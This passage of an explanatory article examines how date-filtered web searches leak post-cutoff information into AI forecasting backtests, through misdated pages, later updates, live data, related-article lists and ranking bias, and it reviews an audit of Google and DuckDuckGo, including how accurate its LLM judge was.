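A filter that sets an upper limit lets a later page through only if the page's assigned date is too early. Suppose the local newspaper from the bridge example published a separate article on 20 June 2025 about the reopening and never edited it. The table shows how a filter would treat this article if a search service dated it three months too early or three months too late.

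| Cutoff | Should the forecaster see the article? | If dated 20 March | If dated 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | No | Dropped | Dropped |
| 1 April | No | Kept, and reveals the answer | Dropped |
| 1 August | Yes | Kept | Dropped, so evidence is lost |
| 1 October | Yes | Kept | Kept |

A page with assigned date d and information date i leaks at cutoff t if d ≤ t < i. The cutoff has to fall in the gap between the two dates, so a larger error causes leaks at more cutoffs. For cutoffs spread evenly over 2025, a date one day too early would cause a leak at one cutoff in 365, while the March date would cause leaks at about a quarter of the cutoffs.

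With a lower limit, the harmful error is a date that is too late. A search for pages from after 1 August will return the June article if its assigned date is 20 September. Some backtests, such as Halawi and colleagues', use both limits, so an old page dated too late can turn up as recent news. Such a page doesn't leak the outcome, but it can mislead the forecaster.

### Which mistakes make a date too early?

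Rounding a date can make a page seem older than it is. When a page gives only a year, htmldate dates it to 1 January, so a page published after the cutoff can appear to predate it. Rounding to the end of the year would be safer for a backtest, although it would exclude some pages that were published before the cutoff.

A site's template can cause date errors in either direction. If it puts a fixed date on every page, such as the day the site launched, all later pages look older than they are. Other templates print the current date at the top of every page, as a newspaper's website might, so an old article looks new each time a crawler fetches it.

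A program may also take an unrelated date from the text as the publication date. Most articles discuss past events, so these dates tend to be too early. An obituary gives a date of birth, and an article about an anniversary gives the date of the original event. An announcement of next year's conference would give a date that is too late.

The effect of a missing date depends on how the search service handles it. If the service drops undated pages, the forecaster loses some evidence but gets no leaks from them. If it keeps them, they pass the filter at every cutoff, however new they are. The service may also guess the date, and the guess can be too early or too late. Many computer systems count time from 1 January 1970, so if a program carelessly stores a missing date as zero, the page can appear to date from 1970, which is earlier than any cutoff a researcher would choose.

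A first crawl date is too early for a page's current content when the site reuses the address. If a central bank announces every interest rate decision at the same address, the latest announcement can appear to be years old.

When one site republishes another's article, the copy may keep the original date. This is harmless if the text is unchanged, but an updated copy can include later information under the old date. For example, the American broadcaster PBS republished *A historical timeline of U.S. relations with Iran* (2023) from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. PBS gives the publication date as 16 September 2023 and the last update as 22 June 2025, and the page links to a video about the direct American attack on Iran that month. A search service that used the publication date would let the page past a January 2024 cutoff, while one that used the update date would exclude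 it.

Moving a site to new software usually makes dates too late. The new system may record the day of the move as the publication date of every article it imports. If the articles' web addresses also change, search services will treat them as new pages, and their first crawl dates will be too late as well. A backtest with a cutoff before the move could then lose the site's whole archive, though these errors don't leak answers by themselves.

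### When is a crawl date safe?

Suppose a search service uses the first crawl date as a page's assigned date. The text the crawler fetched on that date can't report anything that happened later. If that date is on or before the cutoff, that text is safe to show to the forecaster, whatever dates the publisher has put on the page.

This guarantee covers only the text fetched on day c. If the crawler returns later and the service replaces the text but keeps the old date, the page may include anything that became public before the latest crawl. The updated article about the bridge repairs, if dated by its first crawl on 6 March, would leak at any cutoff from 6 March to 19 June. A service can avoid this by showing the text from the first crawl, or by comparing the cutoff with the date it fetched the text it shows. Neither option suits a search engine whose users want current pages.

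Even with refreshed text, a filter on the first crawl date still drops most new pages that carry a false early date.

Exa's crawl date settings no longer give this protection. According to its changelog, Exa still accepts requests that include them but ignores the settings. At first it did so without warning, so a backtest that relied on `endCrawlDate` would have kept receiving results after that filter stopped working. Exa later added warnings about settings that have no effect.

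Exa now offers a different protection for backtests called Snapshot, a research preview that returns stored versions of pages as they were at a time the developer chooses.

### Later pages that passed a date filter

Paleka and colleagues found their Nobel Prize example by searching for "Nihon Hidankyo", the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors that won the Peace Prize in October 2024. The page that mentioned the prize had a stated publication date of 14 January 2024, so it could leak the winner in a search with any cutoff between that date and the announcement almost nine months later.

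The page may have been new in October with a wrong date, or it may have existed in January and had the news added later; the example doesn't show which. Paleka and colleagues also knew the winner and searched for it by name. A forecaster trying to predict the prize would have had to think of Nihon Hidankyo first, or find the page through a more general query. The example proves that such a page can pass the filter, but not how often a forecaster would come across one.

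In another search, Paleka and colleagues looked for "jan 6" in pages from before 2020. The phrase has been strongly associated with American politics since a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The first result had the wrong date and revealed later information. This case is clearer than the Nobel example because they identify the date itself as the error. They object to the second result, an article about the Electoral College, because it would hardly have ranked so high for this query before 2021.

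El Lahib and colleagues give two further cases from their audit. The first is the question "Will an additional state join NATO before 2024?", with a cutoff of 18 November 2021. One page that passed the filter was marked as last updated in 2020, but it included the fact that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, which settles the question. The page also mentioned events from 2024.

The page was CFR's tracker of candidates in the 2020 US presidential election. El Lahib and colleagues don't specify which part of the page contained the later text that revealed the answer. If it was in the main text, the stated date of the last update was false. But a page about an old election is unlikely to discuss Finland, so the text may well have come from a list of newer articles beside it, in which case 2020 could be the correct date for the tracker itself. Either way, a program that rechecked the page's own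 dates would still have let it through.

Their other case is a more obvious dating error. The question was "Will there be a US-Iran war by 2024?", and the cutoff was 7 October 2021. The filter let through a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025, with "2025/06" in its URL.

El Lahib and colleagues use the timeline to illustrate inference from absence. It seems comprehensive and lists no war, so a forecaster can infer that the answer is probably no. But a filter set to October 2021 should have excluded the page, because it covers events up to 2025. Judging by its web address, the page came out more than three and a half years after the cutoff.

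The case also shows that the search engine did not treat the date in the address as decisive. El Lahib and colleagues do not report which date it used instead. It may have taken one from the text, since a timeline contains many old dates, but this is a guess. A filter on the first crawl date would almost certainly have dropped the page, because a crawler in 2021 is very unlikely to have found an address containing "2025/06".

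### An old bankruptcy story dated as new

The best-known dating error went in the opposite direction. In September 2008, Google News treated a 2002 article about United Airlines' bankruptcy as a new story, and the company's share price collapsed.

The Chicago Tribune had published the article on 10 December 2002, and it stayed in the online database of the Tribune Company's newspapers. Early on Sunday 7 September 2008, a link to it appeared in a list of popular business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper in the same group. The Tribune Company's press release *Tribune Says Confusion Over 2002 Article Started with Google Search Agent* (2008) suggests that so few people were reading the business pages at that hour that a single visit put the link there.

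*Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives Google's account. Its crawler checked the list at 10:17 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday and found no link to the article. It found the link at 10:36 p.m. and fetched the article 19 seconds later. The article had no dateline of its own, but the top of the page read "September 7, 2008". Google News indexed it as a new story and gave it the date of the crawl. The first reader arrived from Google News three minutes later.

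Two of the errors described above therefore occurred together. The newspaper's page displayed the current date above an old article, and Google treated the date it crawled the page as the publication date. Each error made the article look almost six years newer than it was.

The two companies disagree about whether Google had seen the article before. Cohen says Google News first crawled it after following the new link. Tribune Company says Google's crawler had already fetched it from the same address on 2 and 3 September and had apparently treated it as old news. Both accounts could be true if the earlier visits were for Google's ordinary web search, but neither company says so. A record from 2 September would have shown that the article wasn't breaking news, but not that it dated from 2002.

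Accounts differ on which wrong date Google gave the article. The Tribune Company says that Google News dated it 6 September, and the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* gives the same date. The newspaper's own page showed 7 September. Time zones explain that difference, since 10:36 p.m. on the 6th in California was 1:36 a.m. on the 7th in Florida. NPR's Schaper reported that the financial research firm that found the article insisted Google had dated it 8 September, which time zones can't explain.

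On Monday 8 September, a reporter at this firm ran a routine search for "bankruptcy 2008". It returned the United story with its new date, on a page that also had an item about Hurricane Ike, which was then in the news. The reporter thought the story was current and sent a summary to Bloomberg, whose terminals carry news to traders around the world.

Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstruct what happened to the share price. The summary went to Bloomberg at about 10:53 a.m., when the shares were trading at $11.85. They began to fall sharply four minutes later and reached $3.00 at 11:00, about 76% below Friday's close of $12.30. The Nasdaq exchange halted trading at about 11:07, and Bloomberg carried United's denial at 11:16. Trading resumed at 12:30 p.m. The shares ended the day at $10.92, still down 11.2%, although everyone could by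 then have known that the story was false. They were back at the level predicted by the researchers' pricing model on the seventh day after the episode. (The Los Angeles Times puts the Bloomberg post at about 11 a.m. Pacific time, which would be after trading had resumed, so it probably meant Eastern time.)

A careful reader could have spotted the mistake, because the article mentioned a United share price of 97 cents when the shares were trading at about $12. An AI forecaster could miss such a clue, as the reporter did, especially if it reads only a summary.

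In a backtest with a cutoff in 2005, the same dating error would exclude an article that was already public. In a backtest of September 2008 that filtered out older articles, the article would pass the filter and look new. A forecaster that believed it would raise its probability of a new United bankruptcy and score worse, so dating errors don't always improve a forecaster's score.

### Do misdated pages make up more of a shrinking index?

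Errors like Google's in 2008 also remove genuine old pages from searches with an upper date limit, so any misdated new pages make up a larger share of the results. Dropping old pages from the search index would have the same effect. In the 2024 LessWrong discussion of Phan and colleagues' forecasting bot, the writer Gwern Branwen suggested that this might be contributing to problems with Google's date search. Branwen had found the date search badly unreliable and thought Google was "forgetting" old articles, which no longer seemed to appear in any search.

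Suppose a query matches 1,000 pages from before the cutoff and 10 later pages wrongly dated before it. About 1% of the results are misdated. If the index loses 900 of the earlier pages and none of the later ones, the share rises to 10 in 110, or about 9%. If it loses all 1,000, every remaining result is misdated. There are still only 10 misdated pages, but a forecaster that reads the top 20 results is now much more likely to see one.

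Branwen offered this as a conjecture and gave no counts. Someone could test it by taking a list of pages known to be old and checking over several years whether Google still returns them. If the conjecture is right, leaks should be more common at older cutoffs. El Lahib and colleagues found this, but publishers have also had longer to update older pages, which would produce the same pattern.

The "jan 6" search also fits the conjecture. Few pages from before 2020 would have featured that date, so a misdated page about later events had few others to outrank. But it might have ranked first even in a complete index, because it matched the query best.

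## How can a correctly dated page still reveal later events?

A date filter checks a page's stored date, but the forecaster reads the page's current text. In many backtests, a program sends the search service a query and a cutoff date, gets back a list of addresses that pass the filter, and then downloads each page. El Lahib and colleagues collected the pages for their audit this way. Other search services supply their own copy or summary of the text, which may be as recent as a downloaded page.

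In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They studied results from two search services and concluded that leaks came mainly from pages that had changed since publication. El Lahib and colleagues describe similar cases but do not count how many leaks each cause produced.

### Pages that publishers keep up to date

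One of El Lahib and colleagues' questions was "Will North Korea launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024?", with a cutoff of 11 November 2021. The filter let through a chronology of North Korean missile launches by CSIS, a think tank in Washington. CSIS first published the chronology in 2017, well before the cutoff, but kept adding launches until April 2023.

The list now has eight entries for intercontinental missiles after the cutoff, starting with a failed launch on 16 March 2022. The last such entry before the cutoff is from 28 November 2017. A forecaster reading the list in November 2021 would have had to interpret a gap of almost four years, but one reading today's version can look up the answer.

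CSIS put the label "Updated April 25, 2023" at the top of the page, so a program that looked for such labels could have excluded the page. Many publishers label updates less carefully. Chronologies and trackers are among the most useful pages for a forecaster because they show how often something has happened, but they are also the pages publishers have most reason to keep updating.

An update can replace old figures as well as add new ones. Paleka and colleagues give an example from finance, where analysts have long had this problem. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. An analyst who backtests a trading rule on Enron's 1999 earnings may be using numbers that nobody had until 2002. This kind of leak is hard to spot because the revised figure still has "1999" beside it.

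Updates can also help a forecaster by removing misleading evidence. Paleka and colleagues note that an article may have suggested the wrong outcome before its publisher changed it. A forecaster working at the time would have read the earlier version, but a forecaster in a backtest never sees it.

Wikipedia articles change especially often, so the date an article first appeared is almost no guide to its current content. Alur and colleagues asked a search service whether the chess player Arjun Erigaisi would keep his current Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, and set a cutoff of 21 July 2024. The service used the current version of his Wikipedia article. Its reply correctly gave his July 2024 rating as 2778, but also included that he passed 2800 that December and finished tenth in a tournament in 2025.

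These later facts may not settle the question. If it is about his rating in August 2024, passing 2800 in December makes a large fall in August less likely but doesn't rule one out. El Lahib and colleagues allow for such cases by rating leak severity from 0 to 4. A page scores 3 if data from after the date in question strongly suggests the answer, and 4 if the page reveals the answer directly.

### Live data

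Some pages change without anyone editing them. A share-price display, for example, can fetch the latest price each time someone opens the page. The article around it may be years old and unaltered, so a date filter would not necessarily exclude the page, even with a correct modification date.

Alur and colleagues found a leak of this kind when they searched for information on the shares of Tapestry, an American fashion company, again with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. The search service gave a price of about $108.72 on 23 July 2025, taken from a live display on TipRanks, a stock market website. It then inferred from this figure that the price in July 2024 was "likely lower". A forecaster that trusted this reply would have learned which way the shares moved in the year after the cutoff.

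A search can produce this kind of leak even when the query doesn't ask about the outcome. Alur and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A search for "Google stock price analysis" could return a page that gives the answer.

Alur and colleagues eventually blocked a number of pages that often leaked later information, including Wikipedia articles about chess players, share-price pages, and pages about the weather in French cities in July 2024. They tested their system on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark that builds many of its questions from templates. According to Paleka and colleagues, the templates include whether a company's share price, a chess player's rating or the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a later date. The most obvious page to consult for such a question is one that now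 contains the answer. On 21 July 2024, a page about that month's weather in Strasbourg could have had data for only the first three weeks, but today it can cover the whole month.

### Related articles and other additions

For the North Korean missile question, the filter also returned a 2016 article about nuclear deterrence in East Asia from The Cipher Brief, a national security website. El Lahib and colleagues found nothing from after the cutoff in the article itself. But the page's list of related articles included one about an intercontinental missile launch in December 2023, which was enough to answer the question.

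Newer headlines can appear beside the 2016 article even if nobody has edited it, because publishing software can choose the related items when a reader opens the page. The software matches items to the article's subject and often favours recent ones. If a forecaster has found an old article relevant to its question, there is a fair chance that the newer headlines beside it are relevant too.

Comments and advertisements can leak information in the same way, as Paleka and colleagues note.

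El Lahib and colleagues give a "Copyright 2024" notice a score of 0 because it has no bearing on the question. This is reasonable for most questions, but a forecaster that sees the notice can work out that the test is taking place in 2024 or later. Knowing the date of the test is sometimes enough to deduce the answer, as with the question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday.

### What a missing event can reveal

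A page can leak an outcome without mentioning it, as the CNN timeline did by listing no war between the United States and Iran.

A forecaster can infer more from an event's absence from a list if the list would have been likely to include it. Let p be the probability the forecaster gave the event before reading the list, and c the chance that the list would include the event if it had happened. If the event is missing, its probability falls to p(1 − c)/(1 − pc). The table shows the result for a forecaster that starts at 30%.

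| Chance that the list would include the event | Probability after finding it missing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 95% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% |

If the event did not happen, lowering the forecast from 30% to 2% cuts the squared error on that question from 0.09 to 0.0004, almost as low as the zero a forecaster would get by reading the answer.

The CSIS list shows how the inference can go wrong. Its last entry is from 13 April 2023, so however thorough it was until then, it does not include the December 2023 launch in The Cipher Brief's list of related articles. Suppose a backtest asked whether North Korea would launch an intercontinental missile between May and December 2023. A forecaster that took the CSIS list to be current would wrongly conclude that no launch had taken place. CSIS also leaves out some kinds of test, such as partial tests of missile parts, so their absence from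 the list is not evidence that none took place, whatever the date.

The forecaster also needs a reason to think that the list extends beyond the cutoff. If it treats the page as written before the cutoff, it has no reason to infer anything from the absence of later events. CNN's timeline made the inference easy because it covered the years up to 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues told the LLM judge that scored their pages to treat a missing event as evidence only if the source was clearly comprehensive or of high quality, and never to score it above 3. An example in their instructions asks whether two countries will ratify a treaty by 2024. If an official and complete timeline up to 2024 shows that one country has ratified but has no entry for the other, the missing entry scores 3. A register that explicitly rules out ratification by the second country scores 4.

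### Today's ranking of yesterday's pages

Even if every page in the results is old, correctly dated and unchanged, the choice of pages can reflect later events. A query may match thousands of pages, and today's ranking system selects the ten or twenty that a forecaster perhaps reads. Paleka and colleagues point out that when someone asks Google for pages from 2022, Google does not go back to the ranking system it used in 2022.

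Later events could affect the ranking in at least two ways. First, if an old article becomes important after the cutoff, more people may link to it or click on it, and it may move up the results. Paleka and colleagues credit this idea to Branwen. Second, search engines use models to match queries with pages by meaning. A model trained on text from after January 2021 will have learned to associate "January 6th" with American politics, which could explain the high rank of the Electoral College article in the "jan 6" search.

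The imaginary bridge shows how this could help a forecaster. Suppose 20 articles from before the 1 April cutoff discuss when the bridge will reopen. Ten predict that it will open by the end of June, and ten predict a longer delay. A search on 1 April might have returned five of each among its first ten results. After the bridge reopens on 20 June, readers share the articles that were right and forget the others, so a search in September returns eight optimistic articles and two pessimistic ones. None of these articles contains later information, but a forecaster who sees them would think that most observers expected the bridge to open on time.

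Paleka and colleagues looked for signs of this effect by running searches with date limits. Besides the "jan 6" search, they give these examples:

| Search | Date limit | Prominent in the results | Later event |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wuhan" | Before December 2018 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology | The institute became central to arguments about COVID-19 |
| "October 7" | Before 2022 | Conflict in the Middle East | The war between Israel and Hamas began on that date in 2023 |
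| "June 18" | Before 2022 | General material about the date | None; included for comparison |
| "Yamal" | First half of 2022 | A fan forum's discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal, then 14 | He became famous |
| "TV show fantasy" | Before 2011 | Discussion of the book *Game of Thrones* | The television series began in 2011 |

The Yamal search is probably the most persuasive example. Yamal is also a gas-producing region of Russia and a pipeline to Europe that was often in the news in early 2022. At that time only visitors to a Barcelona fan forum knew of the footballer, according to Paleka and colleagues, yet the forum's discussion of him was among the first five results.

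Some of the other searches have explanations that don't involve later events. The American-led war in Afghanistan began on 7 October 2001, so that date was already linked with war before 2022. The television network HBO ordered its *Game of Thrones* series in 2010, so people looking for fantasy television could have come across the book before 2011.

The search for "June 18" returned no mention of the Battle of Waterloo, which took place on 18 June 1815. This suggests that Google does not bring up battles for every date. But Waterloo was just as famous before 2022 as after, and a single comparison can't separate the effect of later events from ordinary differences between dates.

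A better test would compare today's results with those Google gave for the same searches at the time. Without the older results, nobody can be sure that the ranking has changed. Wrong dates or the disappearance of other old pages from the index could also explain some of the results. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that for examples like these they "can only (strongly) hypothesize" that later knowledge is the cause. As with the Nobel search, they also knew what had happened since, so the examples can't show how often a forecaster's own searches would be affected.

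### Attempts to measure the effect

*OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long engineering tasks, measures this more systematically. Its agents search a snapshot of research papers and software packages limited to a chosen cutoff. In tests, the snapshot returned none of 1,100 items created after their cutoffs. An audit found content that was too new, or impossible to date, in three of 300 search sessions for papers and one of 300 for software libraries.

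In a matched-pair test, the snapshot's ranking still slightly favoured papers and packages that became prominent after the cutoff, by about as much as live search does. Restricting what the agents could read therefore did not remove this bias. News articles might behave differently.

The same problem can affect backtests that use stored web pages. El Lahib and colleagues describe a FutureSearch system that ranks pages with a live Google search, then keeps only those it had stored before the outcome was known. FutureSearch acknowledges that the live ranking may introduce bias. Tao and colleagues warn that a search of old snapshots can also use a later index or ranking. They avoid this in their benchmark by running the searches at the time of the forecast and recording the results.

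*A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect under tighter control. Its search systems looked for tables and passages in a fixed collection and could adjust the ranking using records of other searches. One version could use only records of earlier searches, while the other could also use records of later ones. Both versions had the same documents and initial ranking, and could use the same number of records.

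Access to later searches increased the share of relevant items among the first 100 results by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points. The gain appeared in all 12 combinations of dataset, search method and query order. The record contained only the queries and the results returned, not which results were correct. For a set of technical questions in their real chronological order, the gain was 2.72 points. The gain was larger, 4.11 to 9.58 points, when the researchers simulated a system that learned from positive feedback, which is closer to a search engine that learns from its users' clicks.

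The experiment shows that later use of a search system can change its results even when the documents stay the same. But Zhou and colleagues tested research systems rather than Google or Bing, and measured how many relevant items the systems found. Finding more relevant items could help a forecaster even if those items did not favour the true outcome. Neither this study nor *OWE-Bench* measured how much the ranking affects a forecaster's Brier score.

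## What did the audit of Google and DuckDuckGo find?

El Lahib and colleagues ran date-filtered searches for 393 forecasting questions to measure how often later information gets past the filter. Google returned at least one page with major evidence about the outcome from after the cutoff for 71.0% of the questions, and at least one page that revealed the answer for 41.0%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81.2% and 54.8%.

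These percentages depend on how many pages the researchers collected for each question (about 100) and on how accurately the language model detected leaks.

### How the audit worked

All 393 questions came from Metaculus and had known outcomes. El Lahib and colleagues set each cutoff at the day the question opened. The question about new NATO members, for example, opened on 18 November 2021, so anything that became public after that day counted as later information.

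An opening-day cutoff is the strictest choice because it leaves the most time for later information to appear. For example, Finland applied to join NATO in May 2022 and became a member in April 2023. A page reporting the application leaks under the audit's rule, but it would be fair evidence in a backtest with a cutoff at the end of 2022. A page reporting that Finland had joined would leak with either cutoff. Halawi and colleagues used several cutoffs after the opening day for each question.

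For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, each about a different aspect of the question. The model was told to write short keyword queries, and its instructions did not include the outcome, so the searches are more realistic than those of Paleka and colleagues, who already knew which name or date to look for.

The researchers ran the queries with Google's `before:` operator and DuckDuckGo's date range. They downloaded 38,879 pages from Google's results and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo's, or roughly 99 and 88 per question.

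They shortened very long pages before a model read them. They split each one into chunks of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and kept up to 30 chunks, so a page of fewer than 7,680 tokens stayed whole. To choose the chunks they used maximal marginal relevance, a standard method that favours relevant text but avoids repetition. With their settings, each remaining chunk's score is

0.7 × (its similarity to the question) − 0.3 × (its greatest similarity to a chunk already chosen)

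and the chunk with the highest score comes next. If a page's only leak was in a chunk that this method left out, the audit missed it.

The LLM judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For each page, it received the question, some background, the rules for settling the question, the cutoff and the correct answer. Its task was to list every piece of information from after the cutoff and score each one from 0 to 4 for how much it would help a forecaster. The page's score was the highest of these.

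El Lahib and colleagues explained the scale to the judge with an imaginary question, "Will X and Y countries ratify treaty Z by 2024?", and a cutoff in January 2021:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No later information, or none that bears on the question | A "Copyright 2024" notice |
| 1 | On the topic, but no help with the answer | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 |
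| 2 | A weak or vague hint | X joined a related initiative in 2023 |
| 3 | Major evidence, or the answer to part of the question | X's parliament introduced a bill to ratify the treaty in 2023 |
| 4 | Reveals the answer | The official register states that Y is not eligible to ratify |

### How often did the filters let leaks through?

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages collected | 38,879 | 34,454 |
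| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page scored 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page scored 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

A third of the pages contained later information, but much of it, such as copyright notices, may have been harmless. The figures for questions measure the danger better because they count only pages that scored 3 or 4.

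The share of pages with later information was almost the same on both search engines. But DuckDuckGo returned major evidence for 10 percentage points more of the questions, and the answer for nearly 14 points more, even though it returned fewer pages per question. Its leaks must have been more serious on average, or spread more evenly across the questions. The cause is hard to find because DuckDuckGo doesn't document which date its filter checks.

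The chance of finding at least one leak also rises with the number of pages read, and few forecasters read 99 pages for one question. Suppose a forecaster reads 10 of the Google pages, chosen at random. It would see the answer for about 4% of all questions (41.0% × 10/99) if each affected question had only one revealing page, and for close to 41% if nearly every page for those questions revealed the answer. The true figure is somewhere in between. A real forecaster would probably see the answer more often than one choosing pages at random, because it reads the pages most relevant to the question, and those are the most likely to contain the answer.

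Pages returned for older questions were more likely to contain information from after the cutoff. About 46% did when the cutoff was in 2021, compared with about 27% when it was in 2025. This is probably because publishers have had more time to update the older pages and add newer headlines beside them, and because more has happened since the cutoff that they could write about.

Even the 2025 figure is high. El Lahib and colleagues submitted the first version of their paper, which included the Google audit, on 31 January 2026, at most 13 months after the cutoffs of the 2025 questions. By then, more than a quarter of the pages already contained material newer than the cutoff. Researchers who choose recent questions will see fewer leaks, but still many.

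### How much did leaks improve a forecaster's score?

El Lahib and colleagues then used gpt-oss-120b as a forecaster on 93 questions from 2025. They varied what it could read:

| Pages given to the forecaster | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Clean pages | 0.242 |
| Pages scored 3 or 4 | 0.108 |
| Pages scored 4 only | 0.129 |

Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the model had almost no skill on these questions without search, and clean pages barely helped. Pages scored 3 or 4 cut the Brier score by more than half. A forecaster would score 0.108 by giving the correct outcome a probability of 67% every time, and 0.242 by giving it 51%. (The published abstract shortens 0.108 to 0.10, which makes the effect look slightly larger.)

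The researchers picked these 93 questions because each had at least one page that revealed the answer. In the full Google audit, 59% of questions had no such page, so the average benefit across all the questions would be smaller.

The forecaster read only leaky pages in the two leaky conditions. In a real backtest, a page with the answer may be one of dozens, and the others may contain no leaks or point the other way. The forecaster might never open that page, or might give it too little weight. The experiment therefore shows how much leaks can help when a forecaster reads only leaky pages, but it doesn't estimate the score from a typical date-filtered backtest.

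Tao and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 60 settled prediction-market questions that they had not picked for leaks. It scored 0.224 (lower is better) with search results recorded before the outcomes were known, and 0.194, 0.137 or 0.080 with date-filtered results gathered afterwards, depending on the search service. The smallest improvement, 0.030, could be due to chance. The largest, 0.144, is slightly more than the 0.134 difference between the clean pages and the pages scored 3 or 4.

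The forecaster's instructions probably partly explain why the leaky scores were not closer to zero, even though every question came with a page that supposedly revealed the answer. The instructions included a statement that the criteria for settling the question "have not yet been satisfied", so the model had to weigh this against any report that the event had happened. The forecaster was also told that search results might conflict or have ambiguous dates, and was advised to give extra weight to the status quo. A less cautious prompt might have produced a lower score from the same pages.

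Adding the pages with a score of 3 improved the result from 0.129 to 0.108, perhaps because several pages that agree are harder to dismiss than one. With only 93 questions, the difference could also be due to chance.

El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge that using one model, gpt-oss-120b, as both judge and forecaster is a limitation. If the model can recognise that a page reveals the answer, it can probably also use that page to forecast. A different forecasting model might overlook some of these pages, or use leaks that the judge missed.

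### How accurate was the judge?

Two people scored 134 pages on the same scale. The table shows how many pages received each combination of scores:

| Human score | Judge gave 0 | Judge gave 1 | Judge gave 2 | Judge gave 3 | Judge gave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 22 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 |

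The judge matched the human score exactly on 77 pages, or 57.5%. Its most common mistake, giving 0 to a page that people had scored 1, hardly matters because neither kind of page would help a forecaster. Agreement rises to 76.1% if 0 and 1 count as the same score.

The judge was best at spotting pages that revealed the answer, which score a 4. It gave a 4 to 23 pages, and people agreed on 18 of them (a precision of 78%). People gave a 4 to 21 pages, so the judge found 86% of them (its recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.82. People gave the five pages that the judge wrongly scored 4 a 3, which still indicates a serious leak.

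The judge was less reliable at telling a weak hint from major evidence. It gave a 3 to six of the 19 pages that people scored 2, and errors like these push up the 71.0% and 81.2% figures. It also erred in the other direction, giving 2 or less to eight of the 47 pages that people scored 3 or 4.

### Why rare false alarms matter

People scored 68 of the 134 pages 0 or 1, and the judge gave one of these a 3 and none a 4. Even a low rate of false alarms can matter, though, because each question in the audit had about 100 pages and a single false alarm was enough to count the question as leaky. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless page with probability r, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 100 harmless pages is 1 − (1 − r)^100.

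| False alarms per harmless page | Chance of at least one in 100 pages |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 68 | 77% |

At a rate of 1 in 68, false alarms alone would flag 77% of the questions, but only 71.0% of the questions in the Google audit had a page scored 3 or 4. The real rate must therefore have been lower. If errors were independent and equally likely on every page, it can't have been much above 1 in 80.

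The 134 pages are too few to show how much lower it was. If the judge wrongly gave a 4 to one harmless page in 200, it would still have a 71% chance of making no such mistake on 68 pages, so the human check would probably look just as good. Yet that error rate would produce a false 4 for 39% of the questions, almost as many as the 41.0% for which the audit found a revealed answer on Google.

The sample was not random either. People gave 35% of its pages a 3 or 4, while only about a third of all pages in the audit contained any later information, serious or not. It therefore had far more serious leaks than a typical set of search results. This makes the judge's precision look higher than it would be on typical results, because when real leaks are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the pages it flags.

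The judge may also have made errors because it had the correct answer. Having the answer helps it recognise a leak, but may also lead it to mistake a good forecast for one. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, describe a case from Agentic Time Machine, another system for testing forecasters on past events. Its filter also has the answer, and it blocked a correct forecast of award nominations that was fair evidence, since someone had published it two days before the announcement.

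Such mistakes could also distort the experiment on the 93 questions. If the judge mislabels accurate old forecasts as leaks, the pages labeled leaky become more helpful and the pages labeled clean less so. Part of the gap between 0.242 and 0.108 would then come from good forecasts rather than leaks. The published scores can't show how large that part is.

Tao and colleagues tested for false alarms more directly. They had an LLM judge that knew the outcomes review search results recorded while the questions were still open, so the results could not contain information from after the recording. The judge still flagged 3% of them, and for 10% of the questions it found that the flagged results nearly stated the outcome. Some flagged results had legitimately settled the question already, such as one showing a review score above the question's threshold. In other cases the judge was wrong, such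 as when it flagged an article about an earlier game.

This involved a different judge and different questions, so we can't just subtract 10 points from the earlier audit's figures. But it shows the problem is real, even with only about 15 results per question.

Most of the serious leaks were still very likely real. The pages about North Korea's missiles and Finland joining NATO contained the answers. In the human check, people gave a 3 or 4 to every page that the judge had scored 4, and all of these pages contained at least a weak hint. The audit is therefore strong evidence that date filters often let serious leaks through, but the share of questions affected could be well below the published figures.

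### The first version and later checks

The January version of the paper covered only Google. For the version published in July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, El Lahib and colleagues added DuckDuckGo, which gets most of its links from Bing. The added results make it much less plausible that the leaks are due to one company's way of dating pages. They don't provide a second test of the effect on scores, because the January abstract already gave the same figures, 0.108 and 0.242.

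Nobody appears to have repeated the whole audit. The closest attempt is the 60-question test by Tao and colleagues, which included Google results supplied by the search service Serper. With Serper's date filter on, 17% of the results leaked, and the leaks all but stated the outcome for 43% of the questions. This is close to the 41.0% in the earlier audit, but partly by coincidence, because Tao and colleagues used two queries per question instead of 10 to 20, kept far fewer results, and drew 44 of their 60 questions from sport and culture.

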